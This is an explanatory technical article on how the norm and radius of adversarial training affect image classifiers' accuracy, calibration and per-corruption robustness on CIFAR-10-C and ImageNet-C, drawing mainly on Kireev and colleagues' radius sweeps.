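# Choosing the norm and radius of adversarial training for robustness to common image corruptions

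## Adversarial training, perturbation norms and common corruptions

Adversarial training trains an image classifier on altered copies of its training images. To make each copy, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. The main setting is the radius ε, or perturbation budget, which limits the size of the change to each training image.

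Images also degrade without an attacker, through sensor noise, defocus, fog and compression. Whether adversarial training helps against these common corruptions depends heavily on the radius. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range raised this to 82.7%. With a limit of 8/255, which is customary in security research, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training.

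The gain at 1/255 is far too large to be chance, because corruption accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points when the same researchers repeated a related training method with three random seeds. The 0.7-point loss at 8/255 is better described as "no benefit" than as "harm". According to Kireev and colleagues, most earlier papers missed the gain because they used publicly released robust models without adjusting the radius.

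### The objective and the norm ball

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training data as low as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image from the data distribution D, y its correct label, ℓ the loss, and δ the change added to the pixels. The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. In practice, the algorithm attacks a batch of images, computes the weight gradient on the attacked batch, updates the weights, and moves on to the next batch. Danskin's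 theorem, from optimisation, guarantees that a small step against this gradient reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

The set Δ of allowed changes contains every change whose norm is at most ε and that keeps the altered image within the valid pixel range, 0 to 1. The two most common norms in the literature are L-infinity and L2. For an image with three pixel values and the change δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, 0.04. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05.

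Changes with an L-infinity norm of at most 0.05 form a cube around the original image, with sides 0.1 long. Changes with an L2 norm of at most 0.05 form a round ball that just fits inside the cube. Mathematicians call both sets norm balls. The corner (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) is in the cube, but its L2 norm is about 0.087, so it is outside the round ball. This mismatch grows with the number of pixels, so a radius in one norm means little in the other without a conversion.

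The two balls also allow different kinds of change. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value change at once, but none by more than about 0.03. An L2 radius of 0.5 lets a single value change by half its range, but only if all the others stay the same.

### Projected gradient descent and its one-step forms

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which climbs the loss in several small steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. (The name says "descent" because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) One step is

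$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\Delta}\big[\,\delta + \alpha\, s(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta))\,\big]$$

where α is the step size, s turns the gradient into a direction, and Π moves the result back into Δ. Suppose that the three pixel values are (0.50, 0.20, 0.99), the L-infinity radius is 0.05, the step size is 0.02, and earlier steps have reached δ = (0.04, −0.01, 0). The next step then runs as follows.

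1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Say that it is (0.3, −0.4, 1.2): the loss rises if the first and third values go up and the second goes down.
2. Step in that direction. For the L-infinity ball only the signs count, so every value moves by the full 0.02 and δ becomes (0.06, −0.03, 0.02).
3. Project back into the ball. The first entry exceeds the radius and returns to 0.05, which leaves (0.05, −0.03, 0.02).
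4. Clip to the pixel range. The third pixel would now be 1.01, so it stops at 1.00. The altered image is (0.55, 0.17, 1.00).

With an L2 ball of the same radius, the second and third operations change. The step uses the gradient divided by its L2 norm, which is 1.3 here, so the pixel with the steepest slope moves furthest and δ becomes roughly (0.045, −0.016, 0.018). Its L2 norm is 0.051, so projection multiplies all three entries by about 0.98. Clipping again stops the third pixel at 1.00.

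Croce and Hein (2021) justify these two step rules in *Mind the Box*. If the loss were linear, the sign vector would be the most damaging direction within an L-infinity ball, and the normalised gradient would be the most damaging one within an L2 ball. In the L2 case, enforcing the ball and the pixel range one after the other yields an allowed image, but not necessarily the nearest one, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*.

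Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of 2/255, starting from a random point in a ball of radius 8/255. They had reason to think this was enough, because the loss levelled off after a few steps and even 100,000 restarts on a single image ended at very similar values. Practice has changed little since. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robust training methods, uses ten steps of 2/255 at the same radius on CIFAR-10.

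Seven attack steps require seven gradient computations for every weight update, while two older methods require only one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single L-infinity step whose size equals the whole radius. The fast gradient method (FGM) does the same with a normalised L2 step. In the example above, starting from an unaltered image and before clipping, FGSM gives δ = (0.05, −0.05, 0.05) and FGM gives about (0.012, −0.015, 0.046), each on the edge of its ball.

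A single attack step works well only where the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation ball. Mądry and colleagues found that this often holds at small radii, where FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD. At large radii, their networks learned to resist FGSM but had no resistance to PGD, a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. Kireev and colleagues therefore used one-step attacks at small radii, which roughly doubled the computation needed for training, and switched to ten-step PGD at 8/255 and above. Their results for 1/255 and 8/255 therefore come from different attacks as well as different radii.

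Researchers have hoped that adversarial training might help on ordinary images since the method was introduced. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, and its error on unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.

### The radii of security research

Security researchers choose a radius by asking how far an attacker could change an image without changing what it shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted the values already established in the literature: 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. These values are still in use. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes 8/255 as the most common radius for CIFAR, and *VanillaBench*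 (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 models from the leaderboard's tracks at the same radii. It compared each model's accuracy on unaltered images with a published figure for the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training.

| Track, as analysed by Bunzel | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean gap to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
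| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The models differ in size, training data and year, so the rows do not isolate the effect of the radius. They do show the usual loss from training at security radii, which is several points of accuracy on unattacked images.

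The best L-infinity radius in the CIFAR-10-C experiment was 1/255, and common corruptions alter images far more than that. Digital images commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, and 1/255 is the gap between neighbouring levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a sensible classifier should ignore any change too small for the image format to record, and a radius of 1/255 is at that threshold.

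### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced both corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of simulated damage to the ImageNet validation images, and CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10.

| Group | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
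| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a camera that moves quickly or towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, local stretching, enlargement of a small image, lossy compression |

Each of the 15 main corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. There are also four extra corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Few papers report results on these, but they are useful for choosing settings such as the radius without looking at the main test.

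Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the benchmark to measure how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, so they asked researchers not to train on the ones in the benchmark. This rule matters when comparing adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation, which adds random Gaussian noise to training images. Adversarial training uses none of the 15 corruptions, but Gaussian noise is one of them, and training on it also helps with the other kinds of noise.

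The simplest score is average accuracy. Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. Then

$$\text{average accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}$$

Some corruptions are much harder than others; fog, for instance, hides an object's class more often than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, before averaging:

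$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Papers usually report mCE as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. A ResNet-50 trained only on clean ImageNet images scored 76.7 in the original paper, with ratios for individual corruptions ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass blur. A variant called relative mCE counts only the errors that corruption adds to a model's clean error. This can mislead, because a model that gives the same answer to every image makes no additional errors under corruption and so gets a perfect score of zero.

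No standard AlexNet exists for CIFAR-10, so mCE has no agreed definition there. Kireev and colleagues report average accuracy on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, a 100-class subset of ImageNet-C.

ImageNet-C has become a less reliable benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed in *LAION-C* that large collections of web images already contain noise, blur and JPEG artefacts much like those in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such a collection may score well only because it saw similar damage in training. This is less of a concern for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 or a subset of ImageNet, as in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

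### Worst-case and average-case accuracy

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness in terms of the error set S, the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is P[x′ ∉ S], the probability that a randomly corrupted image x′ falls outside S. Adversarial robustness is P[d(x, S) > ε], the probability that a clean image x lies further than ε from the nearest error. A classifier can do well on average on corrupted images and still have an error very near almost every image, because the errors can fill so little of the space of corrupted images that random corruption seldom produces one.

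Worst-case accuracy is also harder to measure. Computing it exactly is intractable for realistic networks, so researchers run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that withstood the earlier ones. Corruption tests need no search because the images are fixed, so the evaluator just counts the correct answers.

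Three accuracies therefore matter in the choice of a radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, norm and radius. Corruption accuracy is the average over all corruption types and severities of a benchmark. A large radius can greatly raise adversarial accuracy but lower clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network at 8/255 that had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% with ordinary training. The ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained at 1/255 had a much smaller drop in clean accuracy, from 95.1% to 93.3%, and its corruption accuracy rose by eight points.

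## How accuracy changes as the training radius grows

### Conflicting results at 8/255

Two groups tested adversarial training at the security radius of 8/255 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and one found a gain in accuracy while the other found a small loss. Ford and colleagues measured 80.9% for the wide residual network released by Mądry and colleagues, against 76.3% for a wide residual network with ordinary training. Two years later, Kireev and colleagues measured 73.8% for their own ResNet-18 at that radius, against 74.6% with ordinary training (their paper also gives this last figure as 74.5%).

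The two averages cover slightly different corruptions, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise and frost, and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are among the benchmark's four extra corruptions. On the 13 corruptions in common, their figures average 77.4% for ordinary training and 80.8% for adversarial training, a gain of 3.4 points. Leaving out Gaussian noise and frost also tends to make adversarial training look worse, because adversarial training helps a great deal against noise. For example, a ResNet-18 that Kireev and colleagues trained at an L2 radius of 0.5 gained 4.8 points over all 15 corruptions but only 2.7 points over the 13.

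Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Ford and colleagues to the network and the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. Ford and colleagues tested a wide residual network, which is far larger than a ResNet-18 because it has many more channels in each layer. Size seems to help a little. When Kireev and colleagues repeated their search for the best radius on a wide residual network, L-infinity training raised corruption accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%, a gain of 9.2 points, compared with 8.1 points for the ResNet-18. The training recipes also differed, for instance in the number of attack steps. Neither group changed these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

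The disagreement matters less than it first appears. On a wide residual network, a tuned L-infinity radius gave 84.8% accuracy, about four points more than the 80.9% Ford and colleagues measured at 8/255. The comparison is rough because the recipes and the averages differ, but on both networks accuracy at 8/255 is well below accuracy at the best radius.

### The sweep over radii

To find the best radius, Kireev and colleagues trained a separate network at each of several radii. They changed nothing else, except that they used ten-step PGD instead of a one-step attack at the largest L-infinity radii. Each network was a PreAct ResNet-18, which puts its normalisation layers before the convolutions. It trained for 150 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.1 that dropped tenfold after passes 50 and 100. They augmented the training images only with random flips and crops, because richer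 augmentation might resemble the test corruptions. They tested each network only after all 150 passes.

The search covered eight radii from 0.01 to 1 for the L2 norm. For L-infinity, it covered 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, in units of 1/255. Whenever the best value lay at the end of a grid, the grid was extended, so the optimum isn't an artefact of where the search stopped.

| L2 training radius | Corruption accuracy | Change from ordinary training |
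|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.6% | – |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | +3.6 points |
| 0.05 | 81.9% | +7.3 |
| 0.08 | 83.1% | +8.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | +8.8 |
| 0.15 | 83.3% | +8.7 |
| 0.2 | 82.9% | +8.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | +4.8 |
| 1 | 73.7% | −0.9 |

Training with even the smallest L2 radius, 0.01, reduced error by 3.6 points. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, would move each value by about a twentieth of the gap between neighbouring 8-bit levels. At the best radius, 0.1, the average error fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, a reduction of about a third.

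Accuracy is highest at radii from 0.08 to 0.15, where it varies by at most 0.3 points. Repeated runs of a related method varied by about 0.2 points, so it's unclear which radius in that range is best. Halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, while doubling it to 0.2 lowers accuracy by only 0.5. A tenfold error lowers accuracy by 5.2 points at a radius of 0.01 and by 9.7 points at a radius of 1.

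The L-infinity curve has the same shape, but its peak, 82.7% at a radius of 1/255, is slightly lower than the L2 peak. Of the radii customary in security work, an L2 radius of 0.5 preserves a little over half of the possible gain, while an L-infinity radius of 8/255 preserves none of it.

The researchers chose the best radius in the sweep using the same 15 corruptions on which they reported accuracy, which can overstate the accuracy at that radius. To check this, they chose again using the four extra corruptions, and on CIFAR-10 the best radius for each norm did not change. The average also hides differences between corruptions. Accuracy on frost is highest at a radius of about 0.05, while accuracy on impulse noise is highest at 0.5.

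### Smaller losses from corruption, lower clean accuracy

Why does accuracy rise and then fall? It helps to split corruption accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{corrupted}}(\varepsilon) = A_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon) - L(\varepsilon)$$

A is accuracy, ε is the training radius, and L is the accuracy lost when the test images are corrupted. Accuracy on corrupted images is therefore clean accuracy minus L. Adversarial training lowers L, but it also lowers clean accuracy.

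With ordinary training, Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 95.1% and a loss from corruption, L, of 20.5 points. Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.1 lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, to 93.6%, and halved the loss to 10.2 points. L-infinity training at 1/255 gave a similar loss of 10.6 points.

Both effects are visible in the results for the benchmark's five severities.

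| Test images | Ordinary training | L2 training at 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 points |
| Severity 1 | 87.6% | 91.1% | +3.5 |
| Severity 2 | 82.3% | 88.8% | +6.5 |
| Severity 3 | 76.2% | 85.5% | +9.3 |
| Severity 4 | 69.2% | 79.8% | +10.6 |
| Severity 5 | 57.9% | 71.8% | +13.9 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images because they have no corruption to resist. It raises accuracy on corrupted images, even at the mildest severity, and the gain grows with each severity level. A network that gains 14 points on badly damaged images would therefore gain little overall, or even lose a little accuracy, if nearly all images were clean.

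AdvProp, a form of adversarial training that normalises clean and attacked images separately, fits this pattern. It had higher clean accuracy than plain L-infinity training (94.7% against 93.3%). It was also more accurate on corruptions at severity 1 (91.5% against 90.8%), but less accurate at severity 5 (69.5% against 71.2%). Kireev and colleagues attribute its advantage on mild corruptions to its higher clean accuracy.

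The same split explains why corruption accuracy falls at large radii, if the loss from corruption stops shrinking while clean accuracy keeps falling. The paper gives no clean accuracy for the largest L2 radii, but it should be at least as high as accuracy on the easiest corruption, because corruption rarely makes an image easier to recognise. At a radius of 1, the easiest corruption is JPEG compression, at 81.5%. The average over all corruptions is 73.7%, so the loss from corruption must still be at least 7.8 points. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.1 reduced this loss by 10.3 points, but increasing it from 0.1 to 1 reduced it by at most another 2.4. Corruption accuracy fell by 9.7 points between radii of 0.1 and 1, probably mostly because clean accuracy fell.

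Kireev and colleagues also explain the fall as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy that the choice of radius has to balance. This describes the average well but doesn't fit every corruption. Accuracy on fog and contrast falls from the smallest radius onwards, and by much more than clean accuracy does, so the accuracy lost to these two corruptions grows with the radius.

### A test with clean accuracy alone

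In the sweep, the radius changes clean accuracy and robustness together, so the effect of clean accuracy alone is hard to isolate. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the two, although it was designed for another purpose.

They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. They inserted a bottleneck layer before the final layer to compress the network's representation of the image into a few numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and they tried bottlenecks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 numbers, training five networks at each width. Clean accuracy varied widely because a narrow bottleneck makes classification harder. They then measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and under a PGD attack with an L-infinity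 radius of 2/255.

| Bottleneck width | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Corruption accuracy as a share of clean | Adversarial accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 87% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 85% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 85% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 87% | 13.8% |

Corruption accuracy follows clean accuracy closely. Clean accuracy falls by 31.5 points and corruption accuracy by 27.0 from the widest bottleneck to the narrowest, and the ratio between them barely changes. Adversarial accuracy changes by only 2.3 points.

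This supports one half of the explanation for the curve, that when clean accuracy falls and nothing else makes the network more robust, corruption accuracy falls almost as much. The other half is that adversarial training raises the ratio of corruption accuracy to clean accuracy. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, this ratio was 78% with ordinary training and 89% with L2 adversarial training at radius 0.1, whereas the bottleneck in the study by Stevinson and colleagues left it unchanged. The ratios themselves shouldn't be compared directly between the two studies, because Stevinson and colleagues used a different kind of network and much heavier augmentation.

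Stevinson and colleagues ran the comparison to rule out a simple explanation of adversarial examples, that a network with less capacity is more fragile in every way. They propose that much of the vulnerability comes from superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The final layer assigns each class a direction in the bottleneck, and a class's score depends on how far the image's representation points along that direction. Ten directions can't all be at right angles in two or three dimensions, so moving the representation towards one class also changes the scores of others.

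An attacker can calculate which push is most effective. In a simplified linear network, where a matrix W maps the input into the bottleneck, the change of limited L2 size that most favours class k over class j is

$$\delta \propto W^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In these simplified networks, PGD changed images in nearly this direction. The cosine similarity between its changes and the formula was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. There is no reason to expect fog or blur to change an image in the same direction, which would explain how a network can be accurate on most corrupted images and still fail on most attacked ones.

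The adversarial column is weaker evidence than it appears, because even the widest bottleneck left only 13.8% accuracy under attack. Accuracy had little room to fall further, and a weaker attack might have revealed larger differences between the widths. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for a link between clean and corruption accuracy than for the lack of one between clean and adversarial accuracy.

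### Adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy depends on both the training radius and the radius of the test attack. For a given network, increasing the test radius cannot raise the true adversarial accuracy, because every change allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. Kireev and colleagues note that robustness to attack extends little beyond the training radius, so a network that has to withstand attacks of 8/255 needs training at about that radius.

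Sweeps over the training radius are easy to misread when researchers attack each network at its own training radius, because the test gets harder as the radius grows. The reported accuracy can then fall from one network to the next even though each is harder to fool than the last. Attacking every network at the same radius shows how much protection each training radius provides.

Kireev and colleagues compared ordinary training with three kinds of adversarial training that they had tuned for corruption accuracy, one of which was L2 training at radius 0.1. They attacked the trained networks at L2 radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, using a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, with 100 steps and five random restarts. All three kinds of adversarial training gave much more robustness than ordinary training, so the radius that is best for corruptions also protects against small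 attacks.

Corruption accuracy and adversarial robustness improve together up to an L2 training radius of about 0.1. Beyond that, adversarial robustness keeps improving but corruption accuracy does not, and Kireev and colleagues conclude that choosing the most adversarially robust network doesn't give the best results on corruptions. Security researchers accept a much larger loss of clean accuracy because they need the network to withstand larger perturbations. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 8/255 kept 45.8% accuracy under attacks of that size, while the transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, which had no adversarial training, kept less than 14% under attacks of 2/255.

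At large radii, the measured adversarial accuracy also depends on the attack used in training and testing. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained with FGSM at 8/255, which catastrophic overfitting had left defenceless against PGD. Its accuracy against FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255.

A perfect attack would be at least as effective at 6/255 as at 2/255, because every change allowed at the smaller radius is also allowed at the larger one. FGSM can be less effective at 6/255 because it tries only one point, at the full distance. During training, the network learned to classify that point correctly but began to misclassify points between it and the original image. PGD finds these errors because it moves in smaller steps. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", since the network has adapted to one size of change.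 Testing with FGSM alone can therefore make a network trained at a large radius look robust when it isn't.

The training method SORA estimates how sharply the loss curves and adjusts the length of its single attack step to match. In an experiment on small images of tissue, removing this adjustment raised clean accuracy from 84.7% to 89.9% but lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. The nominal radius was 8/255 in both cases. Two networks trained with the same stated radius can therefore have quite different clean and adversarial accuracy, which is one more reason to be careful when comparing results from different training recipes.

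### Calibration

A classifier also states how confident it is in each answer, and this confidence can be wrong even when the answer is right. If a network is 90% confident about each of 100 images, it should get about 90 of them right. To measure how far a network departs from this, researchers sort its predictions into B groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the accuracy:

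$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\,\big|$$

Here n is the number of images, n_b is the number in group b, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that group. The result is the expected calibration error, and lower is better. Kireev and colleagues used 15 groups. They also measured the error after temperature rescaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a constant to make its predictions more or less confident without changing the predicted class or the accuracy. They chose the constant using only clean test images.

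| Training of the ResNet-18 | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images | Corrupted images, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 3.9% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| L2, 0.1 | 3.7% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

On corrupted images, adversarial training at the best L2 radius cut the calibration error by more than a third without rescaling and by almost half with it. Rescaling corrects a network that is overconfident by a similar amount on all images. Adversarial training still helped after this correction, so it does more than lower the network's confidence uniformly. On clean images, calibration got worse by about one point.

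As the radius grows past its best value for accuracy, the calibration error on corrupted images continues to fall for both norms, even though the network makes more mistakes. Kireev and colleagues explain this with the extreme case of a network that has learned nothing and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. On a test set with equally many images of each class, it is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy and its calibration error is zero.

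If a network is overconfident in every group, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Rescaling had to lower the confidence of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they were overconfident overall. If they were also overconfident in every group of corrupted images, their average confidence was about 91% with ordinary training (74.6% accuracy plus 16.6 points of calibration error) and about 94% with L2 training at radius 0.1 (83.4 plus 10.5). Up to the best radius, then, calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Beyond that radius accuracy falls, so the calibration error can keep falling only if confidence falls faster.

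Training at a large radius favors less confident predictions, because the network can't classify many of the attacked images reliably and the usual training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is 4.6 for a probability of 1% but only 2.3 for a probability of 10%. Spreading the probability more evenly across classes can therefore lower the average loss on these images.

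Calibration error alone is therefore a poor guide to the best radius, because it keeps falling as the radius grows, even after accuracy has started to drop. Adversarial training also does not always improve calibration. On ImageNet-100-C, L2 training lowered the error from 10.0% to 9.4%, but L-infinity training raised it to 12.4%.

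## Which corruptions improve and which get worse

Adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.1 raises accuracy by 8.8 points on average, but the change on individual corruptions ranges from a gain of 36 points to a loss of 13. Kireev and colleagues report the accuracy of their ResNet-18 on each of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions at every L2 radius they tried. The table shows the accuracy in percent for six of their nine settings, with corruptions ordered by their change at 0.1. The last column gives the best of all nine settings.

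| Corruption | 0 (ordinary) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Change at 0.1 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | +36.3 | 0.2 |
| Shot noise | 60.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 79.6 | +26.3 | 0.15 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 | +23.6 | 0.5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 | +20.6 | 0.2 |
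| Pixelation | 76.7 | 82.0 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 | +13.2 | 0.15 |
| JPEG | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 | +10.9 | 0.08 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 | +6.3 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Zoom blur | 79.7 | 81.9 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 | 77.8 | +6.3 | 0.1 |
| Snow | 82.8 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 | 75.0 | +3.8 | 0.08 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 | +3.3 | 0.1 |
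| Motion blur | 79.1 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 | +3.2 | 0.1 |
| Elastic transformation | 84.4 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 77.1 | +2.5 | 0.05–0.08 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 | −11.0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 | −12.9 | 0 |

The paper gives two values for snow with ordinary training, 82.8% and 84.7%. The first two snow entries in its table of results by radius seem to be swapped, because the printed averages match only if 82.8% belongs to ordinary training and 84.7% to a radius of 0.01.

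At a radius of 0.1, accuracy improves on twelve corruptions and falls on three. The four with the largest gains are the four on which the ordinary network did worst, so part of the pattern may be that they had more room to improve. That can't fully explain it, because pixelation and contrast were almost equally hard for the ordinary network, at 76.7% and 76.4%, yet accuracy rose by 13 points on pixelation and fell by 13 on contrast.

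For nine of the twelve corruptions that improve, accuracy at a radius of 0.1 is within 0.6 points of the highest value in the sweep. The other three, Gaussian noise, frosted glass blur and impulse noise, would gain another 1.7 to 4.6 points from a larger radius. But larger radii also reduce accuracy below that of ordinary training on more corruptions, seven of the fifteen at 0.5 and nine at 1.

Kireev and colleagues conclude that L2 training helps with all four of the benchmark's corruption groups, but their figures for individual corruptions don't quite support this for weather. Average accuracy over snow, frost, fog and brightness falls from 86.3% to 85.8%, because the loss on fog outweighs the gains on snow and frost.

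### How much of the gain comes from noise

The three noise corruptions account for about two-thirds of the total gain at 0.1. Averaging the other twelve separately gives a more modest picture.

| L2 training radius | Three noise corruptions | Other twelve | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 63.0% | 82.0% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 74.7% | 83.7% | 81.9% |
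| 0.1 | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 83.4% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 77.7% | 72.7% | 73.7% |

Excluding noise reduces the average gain at 0.1 from 8.8 points to 3.7. The best radius hardly changes, since accuracy on the other twelve corruptions is nearly flat between 0.05 and 0.1. At the larger radius of 0.5, the usual L2 radius in security research, excluding noise turns an average gain of 4.8 points over ordinary training into a loss of 1.6. A user whose images rarely contain noise would therefore lose accuracy at that radius.

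### Fog and contrast

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls at every step of the sweep. Even at a radius of 0.01, it falls by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. At 0.05, the loss on contrast is 10.5 points, most of the loss at 0.1. Lower clean accuracy explains little of this, because clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points at 0.1. That drop could explain all of the small loss on brightness.

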